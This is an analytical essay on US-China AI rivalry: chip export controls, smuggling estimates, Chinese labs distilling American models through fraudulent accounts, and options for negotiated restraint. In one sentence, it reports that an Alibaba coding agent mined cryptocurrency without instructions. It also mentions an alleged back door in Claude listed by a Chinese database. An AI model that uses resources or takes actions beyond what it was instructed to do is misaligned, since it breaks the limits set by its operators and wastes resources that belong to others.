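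SemiAnalysis gives the largest estimate of the disruption, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That figure includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead with a licence or a new tenant. The firm also expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them overseas. This would fit the gap in the threshold, because a company can run a finished model across many small sites.

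### Have Chinese developers slowed down?

The best evidence that American measures have affected a Chinese model is a delay at Zhipu. The Business Times reported on 26 November that the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. This fits Anthropic's claim that its new defences work, and it doesn't depend on how much extraction Anthropic can detect. The delay also suggests that Zhipu couldn't fully make up for the distillation it had lost.

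One anonymous source is still a weak basis for a causal claim, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Zhipu's employees also have a reason to blame foreign restrictions rather than their own engineering. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Zhipu built its most recent release. Developers often miss deadlines when they scale up that much, with or without American interference.

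The November rule can't have caused Zhipu to miss a November release date, because it had barely taken effect. The same source expected the rule to delay the launch further, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, and says that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the company has already found a way to get more out of a smaller model, although the safeguards may have delayed the larger one.

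Moonshot expects that losing its overseas computing would at least double the time between its major releases, but this is only a forecast, and it also comes from unnamed sources. If a company releases a model every $T$ months, its newest model is on average $T/2$ months old. Going from six months to twelve would make Moonshot's newest model three months older on average, and six months older just before each release. This assumes that each new model would be as close to the American frontier on its release day as before, but with less computing power it would probably be further behind.

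Reports from early December describe halted shipments and lost contracts but no further delays to Chinese models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from Washington on chips and from American laboratories on distillation. The two measures probably reinforce each other, because a laboratory that can't distil needs more computing power to create its own training data, and one that loses computing power has more reason to distil.

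### What four years of earlier controls achieved

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese laboratories have kept producing competitive models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Predictions that chip controls would cripple Chinese AI therefore deserve some caution. Some of these developers allegedly had help from smuggled or rented chips and from American models' answers, so their success doesn't show that the controls would fail if Washington could enforce them.

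Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into one index, then measures how long it took a Chinese model to match an American model's score. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*, published in January 2026, it put the shortest gap at four months and the longest at fourteen. Andrew Lohn's April estimate of about half a year is close to that seven-month average. Both estimates came before Kimi K3 and the latest American models.

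Such figures probably understate China's lag somewhat, because distillation improves exactly the skills that tests measure and American laboratories keep their strongest models private for a time. The gap in ability can also change while the gap in months stays the same. If American models start to improve twice as fast, a Chinese model that remains seven months behind will be twice as far behind in ability as before.

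The effect of the controls is even harder to judge. A steady gap of seven months might mean that they failed, since China kept pace, or that they worked, since Chinese companies have many excellent engineers and might have caught up with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. To tell which, researchers would need to know how China would have done without the controls. The reported effect on Moonshot is useful here because it concerns one company that expects to lose a particular supply.

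Huawei makes the main alternative to American chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, three times American officials' highest estimate of what it could make in 2025. On paper, a 910C has about a third of the B200's processing performance. If Huawei meets its 2026 target and the chips work, China would gain roughly the equivalent of 210,000 B200s. That would be real progress, but a single overseas deal, ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia, would provide about a sixth as much computing power.

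The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. Factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan normally had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted, but designers had several ways to overcome that presumption. BIS has removed some of these ways for designers in China and the other countries for which licences are required. Huawei had earlier obtained large numbers of TSMC chips through an intermediary, so the change may affect Huawei's future output.

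Smuggling may have contributed more than Huawei. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be some 750,000 chips. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records servers by where they were made, while Taiwan records them by where it ships them, and China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 in 2026, typical of AI servers and far above that of ordinary ones.

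SemiAnalysis puts the value visible in trade statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. This is stronger evidence than a few press reports, but the customs category includes servers that need no licence, and it doesn't distinguish smuggled chips from any H200s that BIS had licensed. SemiAnalysis also sells the detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't check most of it. Even so, the statistics suggest that smuggling was still very large after four years of controls. The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia is meant to stop it.

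### The H200s that China hardly bought

In January 2026 Washington loosened its chip export controls instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Trump had announced the change in December 2025, with the US government to take a quarter of the revenue from these sales. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but well ahead of what the company could legally sell in China before.

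BIS attached strict conditions, listed in the Federal Register. The exporter must show that Chinese orders won't delay deliveries to American customers or use factory capacity needed to supply them. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships for use in the United States. To send China the 400,000 H200s mentioned in some reports, Nvidia would therefore have to supply American users with at least 800,000. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

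No H200s had reached Chinese companies by April because Beijing was slow to approve them, and orders appear to have stayed low since. Beijing wanted the business to go to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which need large orders to pay for new factories and better designs.

The episode weakens the case for using chip sales as leverage, because Beijing seems to want an end to American controls without becoming more dependent on American chips. Chinese officials know from their experience with Huawei and chip-design software that Washington can revoke an H200 licence in the next dispute. Trump also permitted the sales before China had publicly promised anything on AI in return, so American negotiators can now only threaten to withdraw that permission.

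Chips may still have bargaining value. While the H200 was on offer, Chinese developers could rent better Blackwell chips abroad and buy smuggled ones at home, so Beijing could protect Huawei's market without depriving Chinese laboratories of computing power. If the November rule closes the overseas route, refusing H200s will do China more harm. A rise in Chinese approvals for H200s over the next few months would be good evidence that the rule was hurting China, and it would give American negotiators something to trade.

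Access to overseas computing may give Washington better leverage, because Chinese companies have already shown that they want it. BIS reviews licences case by case, so Washington could approve some rentals in return for Chinese action against smugglers. But Washington would be restoring access that it has just described as a threat to national security, and Congress might object.

### Slower developers, unchanged policy

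American measures can slow a practice, by delaying a model or getting a lease cancelled, without changing the Chinese government's attitude to it. Signs of a change in policy would include Chinese customs officers seizing smuggled servers, or the Cyberspace Administration asking a laboratory where its training data came from. Neither government has announced anything of the kind. Beijing's most concrete gesture on distillation was its offer in Chengdu in July to act against actual theft. It made that offer before the November rule and before Anthropic reported success with its new defences.

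Where export controls have influenced Chinese policy, they seem to have pushed it away from what the United States wanted. Beijing is reluctant to approve H200 chips partly because years of American restrictions gave it a strong reason to build its own supply. If Huawei eventually makes enough good chips, the controls will do much less to slow Chinese laboratories, and offering to relax them will be much less useful in negotiations. Companies' defences against distillation don't have this problem, because China can't replace access to Claude by building chip factories, though its own models may one day be good enough to make distilling Claude unnecessary.

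Slowing a practice may be worthwhile even if Beijing never changes its mind. Anthropic's measurements and Zhipu's reported delay both support the modest claim that American measures have slowed distillation. For overseas computing, the evidence shows that suppliers and landlords reacted quickly, but not yet that Chinese laboratories have less computing power. Whether they do should become clearer after 17 February, when data centres with large Chinese customers must have a licence or risk losing their supply of American chips.

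## Why do commentators doubt that Beijing will accept limits, and are they right?

Few people who follow the dispute expected American pressure to change Beijing's policy. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues' *AI Safety* (2026), published days before Xi's September visit to Washington, Kevin Allison, a fellow of the Center for European Policy Analysis, predicted that the summit would produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks on AI. The presidents' announcement that week was close to his prediction. In *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai doubted that the two sides would get beyond a statement of principles. He was slightly too pessimistic, since they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel.

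The sceptics are probably right that Beijing won't accept broad limits, but some of their reasons are weak. Most sceptics were writing about an AI safety pact, under which both countries would restrain dangerous models. The three American demands would mainly restrain China, which makes some of the sceptics' arguments stronger and others almost irrelevant.

### How much would China lose by stopping?

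Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, makes the fullest sceptical case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He puts the gap at eight months and lists chip smuggling and distillation among China's ways of closing it. He therefore thinks China is "extremely unlikely" to accept anything that would seriously hinder its efforts to catch up.

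This is convincing for chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Yet *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an estimate that China has a seventh as much computing power as the United States. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a year's output and the second is a stock built up over several years. But China evidently has far more computing power than its own factories could have supplied, so giving up American chips would hurt it.

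Distillation is harder to judge. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes the strongest claim. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and Mahmood thinks a cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent work does. But the lag would also be steady if Chinese engineers were reading American papers and copying product ideas, or if they had started later and were improving at the same speed.

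Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues the reverse. It accepts that a student model can approach its teacher on particular tasks, but argues that distillation can't supply a better architecture or make a model cheaper to run, the areas where DeepSeek and Alibaba have innovated. That is largely right, although one of its examples, the mixture-of-experts design, is much older than DeepSeek. The article then predicts that American measures against distillation could cause a "sudden rise in alignment costs" and a shortage of good synthetic data. Such a shortage makes sense only if developers had been getting a useful amount of that data from American models.

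Both arguments have awkward consequences for the people who make them. Beijing could promise to stop distillation without giving up much if the practice adds as little as Fudan's article suggests, but Washington has almost no chance of getting that promise if Chinese AI depends on distillation as heavily as Mahmood believes.

McGuire's argument barely applies to military fine-tuning, because the PLA already has Chinese models that are at least as good as the American ones it can download.

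Some commentators think Beijing's own fear of losing control of AI gives it a reason to accept limits. Emily Otto, another of the fellows in the September article, thinks the two countries have common ground there. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Alibaba revealed last year that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions. But these worries are mainly a reason to discuss testing and accidents, and they give Beijing little reason to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling Claude or renting Nvidia chips.

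### Does Beijing treat arms control as a trap?

McGuire's second argument is that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) traces that description to the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese text. Hiim and Trøan found that Chinese suspicion had hardened since then, and that many strategists saw American calls for nuclear talks as a scheme to lock in American superiority.

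Hiim and Trøan consider this view too cynical but "not completely unwarranted". When they wrote, the United States had about 3,800 warheads and China a little over 200, and American officials had made few specific proposals that would have benefited China. They suggest Washington might get further by discussing what worries Chinese strategists most, such as American missile defences. The equivalent in AI would be the chip controls, which McGuire wants to keep out of the talks.

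A government can see arms control as a struggle and still sign agreements. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu describes how Henry Kissinger preferred a modest plan for missile talks with the Soviet Union but suggested that President Nixon first propose a more ambitious one to satisfy supporters of disarmament at home. Kissinger added a demand for on-site inspections to make sure Moscow refused it. The two countries still signed agreements in 1972. Wu, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, credits agreements like these with keeping the nuclear balance broadly stable and wants China to learn from them. He notes that China has joined multilateral negotiations but has never held bilateral ones like those between the United States and the Soviet Union.

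McGuire thinks China lacks the experience that made Washington and Moscow serious about limits. Within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought them close to nuclear war, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Jiang also thinks an AI agreement might need "some accident or crisis". But Wu says the test ban placed no real restriction on either country's development of nuclear weapons, and dates the first such restrictions to 1972, a decade after the crisis. If that precedent holds, a frightening AI accident might quickly produce a better hotline but would do much less to make Beijing restrain its companies.

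McGuire also says China has a poor record of keeping arms-control promises, which is too sweeping. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) credited China with joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and scaling back its exports of dangerous weapons technology. China also stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996.

China's record on its missile export promises was worse, and it is more relevant to AI because Washington offered access to technology in exchange for one of them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), on 21 November 2000 the Clinton administration agreed to waive sanctions over Chinese missile sales and resume processing licences for satellite exports to China. In return, China again promised not to spread missile technology. Representative Christopher Cox objected that the administration had traded a waiver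 of American law for a vague promise that China might not keep, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*.

Cox soon turned out to be largely right. On 1 September 2001 the Bush administration imposed sanctions and again blocked satellite exports, after a Chinese transfer of technology to Pakistan had apparently broken the promise (Congressional Research Service, *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). China had also promised to publish rules on missile exports, but had not done so when the Center for Nonproliferation Studies wrote *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. It published them in August 2002. By the summer of 2003, the administration had imposed sanctions on Chinese organisations eight times over transfers to Pakistan and Iran.

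In 2019 the State Department was still reporting sales of missile-related items by Chinese organisations, although Beijing itself had apparently stopped transferring complete missile systems. Beijing seems to have restrained itself better than it restrained Chinese companies and brokers. Companies and brokers do most of the distillation and chip smuggling, so even a sincere promise from Xi might not be enough to stop them.

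### Would a pact bind only the honest side?

The R Street Institute warns against a signed agreement, citing two precedents. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and began building warships without limits, after its rivals had spent years designing fleets to fit the rules. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

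These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. By R Street's own account, the naval treaty appeared to work for about a decade, and Japan's departure was public. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, after officials judged them to be of little military use, so the biological weapons treaty didn't make it give up weapons it would otherwise have kept. The treaty may, however, have made Western governments slower to suspect the Soviet Union.

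The three American demands would cost the United States little in themselves. American companies don't need to smuggle Nvidia chips, so a Chinese promise to stop smuggling wouldn't handicap them. If Beijing cheated, Washington would lose whatever it had paid for the promise, and perhaps some security if American companies had relaxed their defences. A doubtful promise can still be worth a small payment:

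$$C < q \times V$$

Here $V$ is the value to the United States of a kept promise, $q$ is the chance that Beijing keeps it, and $C$ is the part of the payment that Washington couldn't take back. With invented numbers, a promise that would be worth $1 billion if kept, and has a 20 per cent chance of being kept, justifies an irrecoverable payment of up to $200 million. Washington can reduce $C$ by paying in instalments.

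R Street's warning would matter more if Beijing insisted that both countries accept the same obligations, as it may. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster set conditions for the AI talks. It said the United States first had to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. If American laboratories accepted an audit honestly and Chinese ones evaded it, the result would be close to what R Street fears. The talks went ahead in September with no public sign that Washington had met the conditions, so the demand may have been an opening bid.

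McGuire goes further and says that any agreement would be "impossible to verify", which is too strong for a promise on chip smuggling.

### What can Washington offer in return?

In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) argues that technological self-sufficiency "is not a Chinese preference available for trade". As evidence, he notes that when Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, Beijing told customs officers to keep it out and asked companies to hold their orders. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says reports had suggested from the start that Chinese authorities would limit purchases and exclude approved chips from subsidy programmes.

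Khalid is right about the government but wrong that the customer had "stopped needing the product". If Bloomberg's documents are genuine, Moonshot agreed to pay several times the American rate for B300 servers in Qingyang. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* better describes Beijing's aim, which is to keep getting American chips while building a domestic industry that can replace them. An offer that helps China get chips without threatening that industry might still interest Beijing.

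Washington has also given away some of its bargaining power by approving chip sales without a public Chinese promise in return. A House committee put the approvals at nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to a Reuters report of 19 November 2026 listed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), though Beijing may not let them all in.

Meetings between the presidents also benefit Xi whether or not he concedes anything. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Kuo Yu-jen, who teaches at a Taiwanese university, said China's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step". Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher.

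James Lewis, the September article's lead author, claims that China has not really fulfilled any of its past commitments. That goes too far, since its soybean purchases are on track, but China has often fulfilled its commitments slowly and only in part.

Beijing could also demand concessions outside AI. In April 2001 China warned that American arms sales to Taiwan could damage its cooperation against the spread of weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan again in Shenzhen. If Beijing wants concessions on Taiwan in return for restraint on AI, few American officials would think the trade worthwhile.

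### How China puts its own case

China's Ministry of Commerce set out its position most fully on 9 September 2026, in a statement carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation "essentially a neutral technical means" that companies use worldwide, including in the United States. It said Washington was politicising a normal commercial issue to preserve its monopoly on computing power and data.

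The claim that distillation is common is well supported, and Washington and Anthropic both accept it. Fudan's article cites Alpaca and Vicuna, American university projects that trained small models on text from OpenAI's models. But Stanford released Alpaca for academic research only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing products. Neither the ministry's statement nor Fudan's article defends the use of thousands of fraudulent accounts, which is the most serious part of the American accusation.

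The ministry has offered much less support for its claim that American companies distil Chinese models. In July it said that "as we understand it" many had done so, according to CSET's translation. In September it said that some had disclosed doing so. It named no company in either statement. Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* says that American firms have used similar methods among themselves, but gives no example.

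Fudan's best-known example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company that makes Cursor. Developers noticed an internal label that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a Cursor co-founder then admitted that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. But the American company had further trained a model that Moonshot published for others to use, not distilled one through false accounts. Even an American company that did distil an open Chinese model might have permission, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows.

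The article's comparison with books is stronger. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading about 7 million pirated books, which makes it an awkward spokesman for intellectual property. But those authors could sue in an American court and win compensation, whereas Anthropic has little chance of doing the same against a laboratory in China.

Chinese officials also say that the accusations lack evidence. This was a fair reply to the White House's claim in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable. Khalid quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said there wasn't "even frankly time", because Fable had been public only since 1 July and K3 came out on 16 July. Hancock left out a few days in June. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution article,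 reports that Anthropic first released Fable on 9 June and withdrew it after a government order on 12 June. Even with those days included, Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to collect answers and train on them. But the timing has no bearing on Anthropic's evidence of months of distillation from its older models.

The best-supported Chinese complaint is that chip controls are meant to hold China back. McGuire openly wants to widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. In September, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". The controls also have a real military purpose, and China excludes foreign products on security grounds too. After a Chinese government database listed an alleged back door in Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

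That last case comes from *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), which presents it as part of a cycle of escalation. Xiao argues that sanctions and accusations damage safety talks, and asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before they meet. There is some evidence for this. American officials had hoped for a dedicated round of AI talks and a joint working group before Xi Jinping's visit, and got neither. But delays had begun before the American agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September, and the presidents still agreed on an incident channel less than three weeks later. The accusations may have narrowed the talks but didn't stop them. Xiao also criticises her own side, noting that Beijing has yet to say publicly what it wants from the dialogue.

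### Four ways forward

Commentators have proposed or debated four main courses. The United States would directly seek a Chinese concession in the near term in only one of them, trading chips for restraint.

| Course | What China would gain | What outsiders could check | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dialogue with maximum pressure | A hearing, and perhaps limits on American models later | Whether restricted chips still reach Chinese developers | The American lead grows and Beijing still won't negotiate |
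| Exchange of technical practice | Better testing methods, at no cost | Whether both sides send experts and keep meeting | Diplomats come instead and argue about chips |
| Talks without a signed text | Time, prestige and warning of accidents | Whether officials answer an alert | A serious incident happens and nobody uses the channel |
| Chip access in return for restraint | Computing power | Licences, customs seizures and prosecutions | Licensed chips arrive and smuggling continues |

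McGuire proposes maximum pressure, with talks only about safety. Washington would close every gap in its chip controls until China fell so far behind that it wanted limits on American AI. This could slow Chinese developers whether or not Beijing negotiates. But it seems unlikely to produce an agreement, because China has long resisted bilateral talks in fields where it lags, and it has refused nuclear talks because its arsenal is smaller. China may be more flexible when it feels confident. An adviser to the Chinese government said in September that Beijing might no longer insist on linking AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese laboratories had released so many impressive models.

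McGuire's plan would also require Washington to accept at least modest limits on American models. Beijing would want those limits most when the American lead was largest, which is when an American president would have the least reason to grant them.

MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject McGuire's goal of negotiated limits. They want specialists from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and for reducing a short list of risks, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. The talks would not cover export controls, Chinese access to American models or pressure on China's open-weight models. They also think it is too early for the governments to define "red lines" on several subjects, including model theft, as the analyst Paul Triolo proposes.

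Their plan is the easiest for Beijing to accept because it would require almost nothing of China, and by design it would not restrict any of the three practices. It might still help Washington. Former American officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) said that talks offered valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn something too, so Singer wants clear limits on what each side shares.

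R Street favours continuous talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but not enforceable limits. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that officials were already discussing the incident channel, which fits this approach well. But distillation and smuggling can continue while the officials talk, which is what Kuo thinks Beijing wants.

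Sebastian Mallaby is more hopeful about formal rules. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a podcast debate with McGuire, he raises the possibility of using the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI. China did join that treaty, but the treaty let it keep its nuclear weapons while forbidding most other countries to acquire them. This suggests that Beijing might accept rules that recognise it as a leading AI power, but asking it to stop catching up would be very different.

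China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that cooperation on AI is feasible because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier. That argument applies to distillation, where the American accusations concern eight Chinese companies, but not to smuggling or military fine-tuning, which involve many brokers, shell companies and small contractors.

Singer and the two Brookings authors oppose trading chips for Chinese restraint. A columnist in The Washington Times argued in May that lawful sales would reduce smuggling even without a bargain, because buyers would have less reason to leave regulated channels. Lawful sales could have that effect if the chips were as good as the smuggled ones, but the trade in smuggled Blackwells continued after Washington began licensing the weaker H200s.

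The missile deal of 2000 is a useful precedent for such a trade. China apparently broke its promise within ten months, but Washington could and did stop issuing satellite licences. If China broke a new deal, chips already delivered there would keep working, whereas Washington could order overseas data centres to end a rental. Temporary access to rented chips would therefore be a safer concession than H200s.

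### Would a promise against fake accounts be easier?

Beijing is very unlikely to promise to stop distillation as such. The Ministry of Commerce has repeatedly defended the technique publicly, and Chinese government plans encourage it. To enforce such a promise, regulators would also have to decide how much text from American models a training set could contain.

A promise against fraud would avoid both problems. Each government could agree not to support the use of stolen identities, stolen payment cards or forged documents to obtain AI services, and to investigate when the other asked. China could sign this and still say that distillation is legitimate. Xiao lists AI-enabled fraud among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, and suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities, which might include such a rule. The promise would restrict American companies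 very little, because they can download most leading Chinese models without an account.

Beijing's cooperation would help Washington where its own evidence is weakest. The accounts Anthropic cited in its February accusation averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could send that many, so a single account is weak evidence of distillation. A Chinese regulator could trace who had paid for the whole network of accounts.

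Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025, so a Chinese laboratory has to disguise itself to use Claude, even for ordinary programming. If the promise covered every use of a false name, Beijing would be enforcing an American company's ban on Chinese customers. It is unlikely to agree to that unless American companies offer some lawful access, an idea that Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in Washington.

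Beijing is more likely to accept a promise that covers only stolen identities, stolen cards and forged papers, because it could present enforcement as ordinary police work. Such a promise would still miss laboratories that buy transcripts from data vendors or open accounts through real companies abroad. Washington could test it quickly by sending evidence about a few account networks and setting a date for a reply. If Chinese investigators hadn't identified a single payer after several months, American officials would know the promise wasn't working and would have lost very little by trying.
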